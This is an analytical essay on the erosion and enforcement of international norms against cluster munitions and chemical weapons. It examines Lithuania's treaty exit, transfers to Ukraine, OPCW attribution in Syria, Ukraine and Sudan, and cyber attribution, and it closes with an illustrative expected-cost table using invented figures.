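A supplier's choices may be more revealing, because a government that is not under attack is freer to refuse. Since 2009 the annual American defence budget has included a moratorium on exporting cluster munitions, but President Joe Biden sent them to Ukraine at least seven times. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) explains that he used the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets a president supply such weapons after declaring that doing so is "vital to the security interests of the United States" and notifying Congress. The administration announced the transfers but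 did not disclose the quantities.

In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the US Department of Defense, reversing the halt in production it had announced in 2020. The Monitor also found evidence that the United States intends to resume its own production, and that North Korea has supplied cluster munitions to Russia.

In August 2026, the State Department notified Congress of a proposed transfer of cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine. Türkiye had asked for American permission because the weapons are of American design, although Turkish factories made some of them under licence. The package contains 47,000 artillery shells, 2,524 rockets and 70 ballistic missiles. Together they hold more than ten million submunitions, equal to almost 6 percent of the number that the treaty's members have destroyed since 2008. In 1994, the American army retired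 the guns that fired these shells. Türkiye had long declared that it would neither use nor transfer cluster munitions, according to Bianet's *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, US congress records show*. The notice does not show that any of the weapons have arrived, and Congress had the power to block the transfer.

Production also seems to be spreading. The Monitor found evidence of new production in four countries in its 2025 survey and in nine a year later. The nine included Poland and Romania, which had previously indicated they were not making cluster munitions. Some of the increase may reflect better information. For example, the Monitor added Ukraine to its wider list of producers in 2026 after re-examining evidence about a 2019 missile test.

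### The members' record

By contrast, researchers have confirmed no use of cluster munitions by any treaty member since 2008, and no production or transfer by any state after it joined. Of the 42 members that had held stockpiles, the last five finished destroying them after mid-2022, ending with Peru in December 2023. The war in Ukraine did not lead these five to keep their remaining stocks, though most members face no enemy like Russia.

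Some members have come close to assisting others, however. American cluster munitions crossed Germany on their way to Ukraine. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the Monitor's findings, lists private companies from Bulgaria, another member, among the intermediaries for the proposed Turkish transfer. Greece reportedly planned to send cluster munitions to Ukraine through the Czech Republic, also a member, but the Monitor could not confirm the transfer. Campaigners argue that letting the weapons cross a member's territory amounts to prohibited assistance. A member that reads the ban on assistance more narrowly can make it easier for a friendly state to use cluster munitions while refusing to use them itself.

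The most serious doubt concerns Mali, which has joined the ban. RFI's *Mali Conflict Enters Dangerous New Phase With Banned Cluster Bombs* describes two air strikes in northern Mali in May 2026. Specialists who examined images from the strikes identified a Russian-made RBK-500, the type of cluster bomb found in Syria. Mali's army claimed both strikes as counter-terrorism operations but did not mention the weapon or answer RFI's questions. Mali said in 2016 that it had no cluster munitions, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor.

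Africa Corps, a Russian force that fights alongside Mali's army, may have dropped the bombs. Mine Action Review argues that Mali would have broken the treaty even if it did, because a member is responsible for the foreign forces it contracts. The Monitor treats the user as unconfirmed, which is defensible. But its summary states that there have been no reports or allegations of use by any member, which is hard to reconcile with RFI's reporting.

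### What the users said

The Russian and Ukrainian governments both defend the legality of cluster munitions, but only Ukraine is open about using them. Ukraine's military says it follows the laws of war when it does. In saying so, it accepts the older rule protecting civilians but does not address the newer rule against the weapon itself.

In its notice on the Turkish weapons, the State Department wrote that Ukraine needed more firepower to resist the invasion, that Türkiye wanted to spend its money on newer systems, and that Ukraine "already possesses munitions of the same or essentially similar type". The last reason is the most damaging for the norm, because the United States had itself sent Ukraine cluster munitions and was now citing Ukraine's existing arsenal as a reason to send more. Officials treated an earlier violation as a precedent, whereas supporters of condemnation expect diplomats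 to avoid repeating one.

The United States has also become more open about its decisions on cluster munition transfers. In 2016 the White House did not announce that it was withholding the weapons from Saudi Arabia, but from 2023 it announced that it was supplying them to Ukraine. The two cases are not fully comparable, because the law requires notice to Congress for some transfers and Ukraine was a far more popular recipient.

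Thailand's statements have moved in the same direction. In 2011 its army insisted that its shells were not cluster munitions, and in December 2021 Thailand voted for the UN resolution that promotes the ban. By July 2025 the army was defending the weapon, and Mines Action Canada reported that a military spokesperson had confirmed its use against Cambodia. If the stigma had been growing, Thailand's excuses should have become narrower over those fourteen years.

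The evidence on Iran is thin. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the Cluster Munition Coalition reported any Iranian statement about cluster munitions when they described Iran's attacks in Israel. Silence might mean that Iran regards cluster warheads as ordinary, or only that it did not want to discuss them.

Most of the loudest complaints came from governments under attack or from their attackers' rivals. The Cluster Munition Monitor treats protests by Israel and Cambodia, neither of which has joined the ban, as evidence that the stigma extends to countries outside it. But a government under attack has good reason to complain about any weapon, and Israel signed its production contract about three months after accusing Iran. Russia, which has used cluster munitions throughout the war, warned that the Turkish transfer would lead to more casualties and cause "serious damage" to its relations with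 Ankara and Washington. These protests show that governments think the accusation is worth making, but they are poor evidence that the accusers would refrain from using cluster munitions themselves.

Cambodia has gone furthest of the states outside the treaty, asking the treaty's president and members to condemn Thailand. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Condemns Use of Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports that a senior minister, Ly Thuch, told them in Vientiane that his country supports the spirit of the ban and has never made or used the weapon. Heng Ratana, who heads Cambodia's mine action centre, claims that Thai forces scattered six to seven million submunitions over 349 villages. Even at 180 submunitions per shell, the load of the large shells in the Turkish package, six million would require more than 33,000 shells, so the claim needs independent checking. Cambodia's complaints would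 also carry more weight if it joined the treaty, and on its own account it has nothing to give up.

### Lithuania's case for leaving, and the reply

Lithuania had never made, held, transferred or used cluster munitions, although in 2015 it had objected to a declaration condemning all use of them. In 2024 its defence officials began saying it needed them because of the threat from Russia. The deputy defence minister told parliament that the country had to "make the most of all opportunities to strengthen our deterrence and defense". That September the other members of the convention banning the weapons asked Lithuania to reconsider leaving, but it left the following March. According to the ICRC, no state had withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty before.

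The official argument was short, but a defender of the decision could add to it. Russia has not joined the ban and uses the weapon, so in a war with Russia the treaty would restrain only Lithuania. A small army facing a much larger one may have to stop infantry and vehicles spread over a wide area, which is what cluster munitions were designed to do. An invader also plans around the weapons a defender has renounced, so leaving the treaty could make an invasion look riskier even before Lithuania buys any cluster munitions. Lithuania would mostly be firing on its own territory, so it would bear much of the later harm itself, and it might reasonably prefer contaminated fields to occupation.

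Article 20 of the treaty gives a threatened government a further reason to leave early. A member that is at war when its withdrawal would take effect remains bound until the war ends, so a government that thinks it may one day need the weapon has to withdraw while it is still at peace.

Mark Hiznay of Human Rights Watch gave the fullest reply in *Statement on Emerging Challenges to the Convention on Cluster Munitions intersessional meeting*, an April 2025 speech for the Cluster Munition Coalition. He objected that Lithuania had argued for using every available means of defence, not for cluster munitions in particular, and that the same reasoning would justify leaving almost any treaty that limits weapons. He also doubted that the exit would deter anyone, since Ukraine had been free to use cluster munitions in 2022 and Russia invaded it anyway. There was also little evidence that Lithuania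 or the other exposed states outside the treaty held significant stocks, or had the doctrine and training to use them responsibly.

He mainly argued that the negotiators wrote the ban for wartime, which is also why Article 20 exists. Nobody at the 2008 negotiations proposed that the ban should apply only until a state felt compelled to use the weapon. If governments may drop a protection for civilians when war becomes likely, civilians lose it just before they need it.

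The ICRC similarly argued that security conditions change constantly, but cluster munitions go on injuring people in the same way, particularly children who pick up the duds. If Lithuania used them, the people living among the duds would mostly be Lithuanians. Bosnia and Herzegovina needed almost thirty years after its war to declare itself free of duds.

Cluster munitions also have military drawbacks. Duds endanger a defender's own troops, as they endangered international forces in the 1991 Gulf War. Lithuania also relies on its allies, and 23 of NATO's 32 members are party to the ban. Their forces are barred from helping to plan cluster munition strikes, requesting them, or storing and carrying the weapons, so a Lithuanian arsenal could complicate a joint defence.

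Hiznay's Ukrainian example is weaker than he suggests. Russia attacked despite Ukraine's entire army, so its decision is weak evidence of what one more weapon would add. Lithuania can also now acquire the stocks it lacks, which it could not do as a member of the convention. The problem of joint operations is harder for Lithuania to answer, because it arises from the alliance on which its deterrence mainly depends. But Hiznay's point about wartime matters most for whether the norm lasts, because if every government that feels threatened also feels entitled to leave, the norm restrains only governments that feel safe.

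### The mine treaty and the fear of a precedent

At least 47 countries condemned Lithuania's withdrawal. But Hiznay reported that Lithuania had told Human Rights Watch it went ahead partly because some allies had shown understanding "behind closed doors". Five states then planning to leave the Mine Ban Treaty said they were hearing similar messages from NATO allies. Hiznay did not name the allies, and the governments leaving the treaties had an interest in claiming support. If they were telling the truth, private reassurance was working against public condemnation.

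Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the mine treaty. Four of them had never joined the ban on cluster munitions. That ban has lost only one member, partly because the European governments most worried about Russia had stayed out from the start. Norway, which also borders Russia, is an important exception and has remained in both treaties.

Members of the cluster munition ban feared that Lithuania had set a precedent by leaving it. Other governments then left the mine treaty, which fits both that fear and Carnegie and Carson's theory that known violations encourage others. But those governments also felt threatened by Russia, and would have had the same reasons to leave without Lithuania's example. A withdrawal by a country that faced no comparable threat would be much better evidence that countries were copying Lithuania.

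Votes at the United Nations have shifted less than conduct. The General Assembly's yearly resolution promoting the ban got 146 votes in 2021 and 138 in December 2025, and 25 of the 138 came from states outside the treaty. But in 2025 the United States voted against the resolution for the first time, alongside Russia. Voting no commits a government to little, but so does abstaining, and a government that still wanted to appear sympathetic to the ban would have had little reason to vote no.

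### The condemnation at Vientiane

The treaty's members met in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026 for their third five-yearly review conference. Only 74 of the 112 states parties attended, along with 17 observer states, and the conference unanimously adopted a political declaration, according to VietnamPlus.

The draft declaration that Laos circulated in July, the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026), states, "we condemn the use of cluster munitions by any actor, under any circumstances". In Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026), Heng Ratana said the adopted declaration also condemns any use by any party under any circumstances.

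This language is stricter than most of what came before it. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Language adopted by past CCM formal meetings* (2021) records no condemnation from the members' meetings of 2012 and 2013, while Syria was using the weapon. In April 2021, after years of reservations from some American allies, the members had still not agreed on a sentence almost identical to the one in the Vientiane draft. The members' words became firmer while conduct outside the treaty got worse. The growing number of attacks may have persuaded some reluctant governments, and Lithuania, one of the earlier objectors, had left the convention. If Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom accepted the sentence without reservations this time, that would be a real change in how they treat the United States.

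The members' draft declaration did not exempt their allies from its condemnation of use, but it was milder about production and transfer. It condemned use by "any actor", which covers both Ukraine and Russia, and named no user. It expressed concern about alleged use in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Middle East and asked those involved to investigate, without naming Mali. It promised only to "discourage" production and transfer. Human Rights Watch had asked the conference to condemn those too, which would have applied directly to the United States. The milder verb suited American allies, but it was not a new concession, because earlier declarations had made the same distinction.

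The draft treated Lithuania similarly. It "deeply" regretted the departure of an unnamed member "exercising its national sovereignty", criticising Lithuania's decision while conceding its legal right to make it.

The norm still attracted support at the conference, where Timor-Leste signed a declaration of intent to join the treaty. But even a country that has suffered from cluster munitions for fifty years can hesitate to give up the option of using them. Vietnam, which has unexploded ordnance on more than a sixth of its land, attended as an observer and backed the treaty's humanitarian goals. Its deputy foreign minister, however, opposed only "indiscriminate use" and insisted on every country's right to self-defence, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam backs efforts to prevent use of cluster munitions, anti-personnel mines* (2026).

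### A members' rule or a wider norm

Since 2022, the norm has looked increasingly like a rule that binds only treaty members. States outside the treaty used cluster munitions when they wanted them, and suppliers delivered them. Before then, there were signs that the norm could also influence outsiders, as when the United States put a hold on sales to Saudi Arabia and Singapore's only manufacturer stopped production. The Israeli contract, the transfers to Ukraine and the American vote at the United Nations suggest that much of this influence has gone, at least where a government has a strong military reason to ignore the norm.

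The norm is under strain among members but has survived. One state out of more than a hundred has left, and the others have destroyed the stocks they declared and condemned use in stricter terms than before. It is too early to call this a general decline, though Mali could quickly change that assessment.

If investigators confirm that Mali's army or its Russian partners dropped the bombs, the response of the treaty's other members will matter more than the violation. If the norm is strong, they will name Mali and demand that it give up any remaining bombs. Another general statement about "any actor" would mean that the prohibition is weaker in practice than its text suggests.

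Further withdrawals would suggest that the norm is weakening, especially if the member leaving is far from Russia or once owned cluster munitions. So would a Lithuanian purchase, because Lithuania's withdrawal has so far been only a signal. For states outside the treaty, the useful evidence will come after the fighting in Ukraine stops. If the United States and Israel then end production again, the war was probably an exception. If they keep producing the weapons and sell them to new customers, the norm's loss of influence on outsiders will probably outlast the war.

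Members have barely faced the norm's hardest test, which would come if a stronger state invaded one of them and a friendly government offered the invaded country cluster munitions. Article 20 of the convention would prevent that country from withdrawing until the war ended, but no one knows whether its commanders would obey the ban.

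## Whether condemnation needs proof of who did it

Nobody has confirmed who dropped the cluster bombs on northern Mali in May 2026. Such uncertainty is more common with chemical weapons and cyber operations. Gas disperses, each side can blame the other for releasing it, and an intruder can route an attack on a computer network through machines in several countries. If condemnation works only against a proven culprit, it can do little about such attacks, and probably little about AI. The history of chemical weapons only partly supports that conclusion. Governments have ignored gas attacks when they knew who was responsible, and they have also acted before any international body named a culprit.

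### Iraq in the 1980s and Syria in 2013

Iraq used gas against Iranian troops in the war of 1980 to 1988 and against its own Kurdish citizens. Governments did little in response, and doubt about who was responsible was not the main reason. In March 1986 UN specialists concluded that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons against Iranian forces, and the president of the Security Council issued a statement saying so.

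The Council's resolutions were vaguer. Resolutions 582, 612 and 620 asked both countries to observe the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids gas warfare, and did not accuse Iraq directly (Horschig and Tezcür, *Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims*, 2021). The United States wanted good relations with Iraq and maintained that both sides were responsible, although there was no conclusive evidence that Iran had used gas systematically. Resolution 620 did note that attacks "against Iranians had become more intense and frequent" (Tezcür and Horschig, *A Conditional Norm*, 2020), so readers could easily work out that Iraq was behind them.

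The reaction to Syria was very different. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The American government counted 1,429 dead, including 426 children, while British intelligence estimated at least 350. The Syrian government and its opponents denied using chemical weapons. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who was responsible. The American, British and French governments blamed President Bashar al-Assad's forces, citing their own evidence, and the United States threatened air strikes.

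In September the United States and Russia agreed on a deal requiring Syria to declare and destroy its chemical weapons, according to E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by the following year inspectors had verified the destruction of everything it had declared. The threat of air strikes probably did more to bring this about than condemnation did. But as Price observed at the time, about 100,000 deaths from other weapons had not led any country to consider intervening. The stigma on gas helps explain why this attack led to a threat of force when those deaths had not. Price conceded that treating gas as exceptional makes other weapons seem more acceptable.

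Syria's government then kept using chemical weapons. It dropped cylinders of chlorine, which has many legal uses, and in April 2017 it used sarin, which it should no longer have had. Its declaration had been incomplete. By March 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, had resolved only seven of the 26 problems it had found there since 2014. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). Syria had declared 26 sites, but officials told the Security Council in January 2026 that more than 100 others might have been involved (United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*). In May 2026, inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of munitions that Assad had hidden from them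 (Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*).

Price wrote his optimistic assessment before most of these attacks. The Clingendael Spectator, a Dutch foreign policy magazine, describes the later record better. It says that chemical weapons became normal in Syrian military operations, but people around the world still talked about them as special. The norm therefore still shaped speech but failed to control the conduct of a state party. It may still have saved lives, because chlorine kills far fewer people than sarin and Syria had given up most of its known stock of nerve agents. The 2013 outcry achieved partial disarmament, which is more than the resolutions on Iraq achieved.

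### How investigators came to name the culprit in Syria

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which began work in Syria in 2014, could establish whether somebody had used a chemical weapon, but not who. In 2015 the Security Council therefore created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. It found that the Syrian government had used sarin in April 2017 and chlorine repeatedly, and it also blamed the Islamic State group, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The mechanism closed after Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the Council's renewal of its mandate in October and November 2017.

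The OPCW, where no state has a veto, then took up the task. On 27 June 2018 its members instructed the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, and the secretariat's Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later. The team may name individuals, groups and governments if it has "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. It cannot convict anybody, make a final finding that a state has broken the treaty, or compel anyone to hand over evidence. It sends its findings to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and gives information to a UN body that prepares case files for courts.

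The team's fifth report, OPCW (2026), shows how much work a single attribution can take. On the evening of 1 October 2016, a cylinder fell on a cave system at Kafr Zeita, about 300 metres from a hospital, and released chlorine that injured 35 people whom the investigators could name. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples. The OPCW had kept the cylinder's remains since April 2017. Analysts measured chloride in the corrosion inside it, tested its paint for a marker of exposure to reactive chlorine, and studied how its brass valve had lost zinc. They used the chemical data to assess whether someone could have staged the scene. The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama airbase, operating under the control of a unit called the Tiger Forces, had dropped the cylinder.

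It published this in January 2026, more than nine years after the attack and a year after Assad had fled the country. By then the team had reported on seven incidents. It chooses incidents partly by how serious they were and how much reliable information exists, so it is less likely to examine attacks that left few traces.

Evidence can also disappear while investigators wait. In 2021 Assad's government told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had destroyed two gas cylinders crucial to the inquiry into a 2018 attack at Douma (Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021)). In January 2026, under a new government that was otherwise cooperating, inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. Officials said somebody had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard.

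Assad's government had rejected the findings. When the team blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack on Saraqib, the foreign ministry called the charge "fabricated" and denied using poison gas in any Syrian town or village (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*). That same month, April 2021, the OPCW's members suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. Members could hardly have justified this penalty without a finding against the government, but it mattered little to a government fighting for survival. Syria began to cooperate only after Assad was overthrown in the war. By October 2026 the members had restored its rights, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

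### Ukraine

The team's mandate covers only Syria. Members could extend it to other countries, but the OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council in March 2026 that they had to decide this case by case. The 2018 decision says that independent investigation would help attribute chemical attacks everywhere, but he read this as a principle, not as an instruction to his staff. The British government disagrees, and in its *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* it urged the secretariat to identify those responsible for attacks in Ukraine under existing mandates, arguing that the Council could not respond properly without attribution.

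OPCW teams visited Ukraine three times and confirmed CS, a tear gas, in several samples from the battlefield, which leaves little doubt about the substance. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use CS against a riot but forbids it as a method of warfare. Ukraine says that Russian troops use it to drive soldiers out of trenches and buildings, where they can be shot. Each side accuses the other of using chemical weapons, and Russia has also asked the OPCW for a technical visit.

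Because the OPCW could not name the user, Ukraine investigated a case itself with the organisation's technical help. It chose a drone attack on 20 September 2024 near Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, in which a grenade was dropped. Quell (2026) reports in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* that investigators found a video of the attack on a pro-Russian Telegram channel. UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* reports that they also traced the type of grenade from a state-owned Russian factory to a military arsenal and then to front-line units. Two laboratories designated by the OPCW found CS in the samples.

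The OPCW confirmed the substance and said that Ukraine's procedures met its standards, but it did not itself conclude that Russia was responsible. This matters politically because Ukraine is both the victim and the investigator, and Russia took advantage. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy said the 79-page report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. He disputed the evidence but did not claim a right to use tear gas in war.

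On 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop its alleged use of chemical weapons (The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). They also asked the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, so they evidently thought Ukraine's own finding was not enough. Britain went further and accused Russia of violating Article 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). But 34 is less than a fifth of the convention's 193 members, and most of the governments named in the reports already supported Ukraine in other ways.

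An independent finding would make it harder for other states to plead uncertainty, although some would find other reasons to stay quiet. Ukraine has counted more than 14,000 incidents and says that about 3,000 of them required medical care, while an inquiry into one grenade took two years. If attribution has to come before condemnation, investigators will never catch up with the attacks. States therefore have to decide whether a pattern of confirmed use and a few well-investigated cases are enough to condemn the attacks.

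### Sudan

In April 2025, before any evidence was public, the United States concluded that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in its war against the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. It imposed sanctions but has never published its proof. Chad, Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau asked Sudan for clarification under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the British government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The army denied the charge, and Sudan set up its own committee to investigate.

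Much more detail emerged in September 2026, when an unnamed Middle Eastern intelligence agency gave newspapers nearly 150 documents, images, videos and voice notes, and several thousand text messages. Many seemed to come from senior officers' phones. *Secret dossier adds to evidence of chemical weapons in Sudan* (2026), a *New York Times* report reprinted by Khaleej Times, describes Brigadier Tariq Hussain, who designed a bomb that combined explosives with about 15 kilograms of chlorine. He wrote that the explosion would leave no chemical trace. By October 2024 he reported having made nearly 300 chemical munitions. In 2025 the army chief, General Abdel-Fattah Burhan, reportedly told him to "remove all traces" of the work. Hussain later advised the committee investigating the allegations, and its interim report said it had found no trace of chemical weapons.

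The messages, if genuine, are stronger evidence of stigma than an official denial because they were private. The officers hid the weapon, as people do when they expect disgrace or punishment. But they still built it, so the norm seems to have influenced their choice of method more than their decision to use gas. Anneleen van der Meer, who researches chemical weapons, explains in allAfrica's *Sudan's Military Is Accused of Using Chlorine Bombs* that mixing chlorine with explosives helps an attacker avoid detection. Chlorine is also easy to get, since waterworks need it. Stigma may therefore push violators towards weapons that are harder to trace.

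The messages are not conclusive. The National's *Bomb tests and dead scorpions* (2026) reports that more than two dozen intelligence officials, inspectors and other experts told the *Washington Post* that the material was credible, but that a firm conclusion would require access to the sites and witnesses. The dossier places one attack at an oil refinery north of Khartoum in September 2024. The French broadcaster France 24 also documented chlorine there, but found large gas cylinders rather than the smaller bombs that Hussain described. There were no confirmed deaths. An intelligence agency that hands over files anonymously may also have its own interest in the war.

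Independent experts have not been able to confirm or reject the chemical weapons allegations against Sudan. The OPCW's Director-General said in March 2026 that he had no authority to act on his own initiative over Sudan. His successor, Sabrina Dallafior, told members in November that no one had given her staff detailed information, even though states could do so confidentially (allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations*). The governments with the best evidence have apparently kept it from the one organisation that many other governments would believe. They may want to protect their sources, but while they withhold the evidence, Sudan can call the charge baseless.

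American pressure may still have had some effect. The programme seems to have closed by the time the United States announced its sanctions in May 2025. Hussain told Burhan, in reply to his order, that the clean-up had happened a month earlier, so fear of exposure may have been enough to end the programme. A simpler explanation is that the army had recaptured most of Khartoum by March 2025 and no longer needed the weapon. Sudan also lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in November 2026, but members serve fixed terms, so this may have been ordinary rotation.

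### Whose suffering prompts a response

The cases of Iraq and Sudan raise the possibility that the response depends less on proof than on who the victims are. Tezcür and Horschig studied when other states strongly punish users of chemical weapons. They used process tracing, which reconstructs the sequence of events in a case to see what led to what, and worked from archives and sources in the original languages. Their cases run from the interwar colonial wars to the civil wars of the Middle East. They left out the Nazi gas chambers, whose purpose was extermination, and attacks by non-state groups.

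They concluded that the norm has always depended on a hierarchy of victims. Spain used mustard gas in the Rif War in Morocco in the 1920s, and other European powers knew but stayed silent. When Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, the leading members of the League of Nations did not try to punish it. Japan used chemical weapons in China, and the Tokyo trials after the Second World War punished no Japanese official for it. In the 1960s Egypt bombed North Yemen with phosgene and mustard agent. The United States knew, but only its arms control agency criticized the attacks, and it did so quietly, partly because American forces were using herbicides in Vietnam. The silence was not due to a lack of proof in any of these cases.

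Horschig and Tezcür compare two recent allegations of chemical weapons use. In 2018, Russian agents in the English city of Salisbury used the nerve agent Novichok to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. A local woman died. Western governments expelled dozens of Russian diplomats, and the OPCW quickly sent inspectors. When Amnesty International accused Sudan in 2016 of using chemical weapons in Darfur, nobody investigated further, and Sudan even obtained a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council.

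Differences between the cases make this comparison less clear. Britain was responding to an attack on its own soil, which any government would take seriously whatever it thought of the victim. It could also invite inspectors to Salisbury, whereas Sudan would have had to invite them to investigate its own conduct. Horschig and Tezcür concede that some of Amnesty's findings needed stronger evidence.

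Their comparison with Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, is closer, because the poison was from the same family and suspicion fell on the same government. The response to his poisoning in August 2020 was much slower and weaker than the response to Salisbury, though Horschig and Tezcür understate it when they describe it as limited to words. The European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on six Russian officials that October. The difference from Salisbury could be due to Navalny's nationality or to the attack taking place inside Russia.

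Ghouta is the hardest case for Horschig and Tezcür's argument. The victims were Syrian civilians, and the reaction was among the strongest to any gas attack. Horschig and Tezcür can answer that the punishment was minor and the attacks continued. But if the victims' identity alone determined the reaction, governments should have responded to Ghouta much as they did to the attacks on Iran's soldiers and Iraq's Kurds. Alliances probably also explain much of the difference. Western governments wanted good relations with Iraq in the 1980s and had no such interest in Assad.

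Their historical cases do show that proof does not guarantee condemnation. Unequal concern for victims can also affect how much proof is found, because investigators, journalists and intelligence services look harder where they think the victims matter. The evidence on Darfur may have stayed limited partly because so few governments wanted to know more. A sceptic who wants better proof before condemning an attack should therefore also consider who has been looking for it.

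### Accusations in cyberspace

Cyber operations add another difficulty because states disagree about the rules as well as the facts. Advanced states can now usually find the machines behind an intrusion, but according to *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, identifying the person or government legally responsible remains much harder.

In *Beyond Naming and Shaming*, Finnemore and Hollis (2020) found that governments were accusing one another of cyber operations increasingly often, but that the accused states showed little visible shame. They always denied the charge or declined to comment, and they did not change their behaviour. The accusers rarely said that anyone had broken international law.

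The law professor Kristen Eichensehr explains part of their argument in a review for Jotwell. Shaming usually relies on a rule that everybody already accepts. A government accused of torture disputes what happened, because it cannot easily defend torture. But states have not agreed on many rules for conduct online, so an accused government has less to be ashamed of.

Accusers have reason to leave the rules vague, because a government that states a rule may later have to obey it. In December 2017 the White House blamed North Korea for WannaCry, malicious software that had locked computers around the world. R Street Institute's *How should international law treat cyberattacks like WannaCry?* notes that Thomas Bossert, the White House spokesman on the matter, avoided calling the attack an act of war or a use of force. Iran was also reluctant to describe the Stuxnet worm's attack on its nuclear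 facilities in legal terms. Finnemore and Hollis suggested that Iran feared others would apply the same terms to its own operations, according to a 2018 draft of their article cited in Berkil's *Accusations and International Law in Global Cybersecurity*.

Finnemore and Hollis nevertheless think that an accusation can help to create a norm, as an "opening bid". Suppose that one state shuts down the computers of another state's hospitals. If the victim accuses the attacker and also says that no state may attack a hospital's computers, it proposes a rule that others can accept, narrow or reject. If other states make the same complaint in enough later cases, governments may come to treat the rule as law.

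Public accusations could help form customary international law, which requires both a general practice among states and a belief that the law demands it. An accusation that names the rule is better evidence of that belief than one that only expresses outrage. But states that complain about cyber operations often conduct their own, which weakens the evidence of a general practice. Lawyers have long disputed whether the same statements can count as evidence of both practice and belief.

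False accusations would mislead others about what states do and what they think the law allows. Eichensehr therefore argues that a government that publicly blames another for a cyberattack should have to provide enough evidence for others to check the claim. This requirement would make lying harder and might persuade governments that distrust the accuser. It would also expose intelligence sources, so governments would probably not make some true accusations.

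Companies and think tanks have proposed an international body to attribute cyberattacks, much as the OPCW's team attributes gas attacks. Eichensehr (2020) thinks such a body should supplement, not replace, the governments, companies and researchers that already attribute cyberattacks. Syria supports her view, since Russia was able to close the only body with a mandate to name the culprit. Sudan shows the weakness of relying only on a mix of separate sources. A government, two newspapers, a broadcaster and an intelligence agency have all pointed to the army, but many states still treat the matter as open.

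A later case went further than most that Finnemore and Hollis had studied. In July 2022 a cyberattack disabled Albanian government services. In September Albania blamed Iran, broke off diplomatic relations and expelled Iran's diplomats. The United States supported Albania and said Iran had broken a norm against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public. Iran denied responsibility. Within days a second attack hit Albania's border control systems, and Albania blamed Iran for that one too.

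The immediate result was therefore the usual one, in that the accused denied the conduct and continued it, even though the accusers had named a rule and imposed a severe diplomatic penalty. The longer-term prediction is harder to test, since one accusation that cites a norm does not show that states feel bound by it. It would be better evidence if a government cancelled a planned operation because of the rule or criticised an ally for breaking it.

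If a cyber norm became as well established as the ban on chemical weapons, accused governments might have fewer excuses, though they wouldn't necessarily behave better. Russia and Sudan both dispute the evidence that they broke the chemical weapons ban, but claim to accept the ban itself. In November 2026, Sudan's delegation reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to the convention's objectives, according to allAfrica's *East Africa*.

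### The expected cost of a violation

A simple calculation shows how the difficulty of tracing an attack can weaken condemnation. A government that is considering a violation might estimate the cost as follows:

Expected cost = P(seen) × P(traced, if seen) × P(condemned, if traced) × cost if condemned

P is a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the government would lose 100 units of trade, aid or standing if it condemned the violation. All the figures in the table are invented.

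| Case | Seen | Traced | Condemned | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster munition | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 50.4 |
| AI-assisted strike | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| AI-assisted strike, better tracing | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 18 |
| AI-assisted strike, certain condemnation | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9 |

In this example, people notice both kinds of attack equally often. The expected penalties differ mainly because one attack is harder to trace, and tracing the AI-assisted strike includes establishing what the software did. Even if other states condemned every traced strike, the expected penalty would only double, to 9. Raising the chance of tracing from 0.1 to 0.4 would instead quadruple it. Campaigners who face a weapon that leaves few traces may therefore achieve more by improving investigations than by seeking stronger statements.

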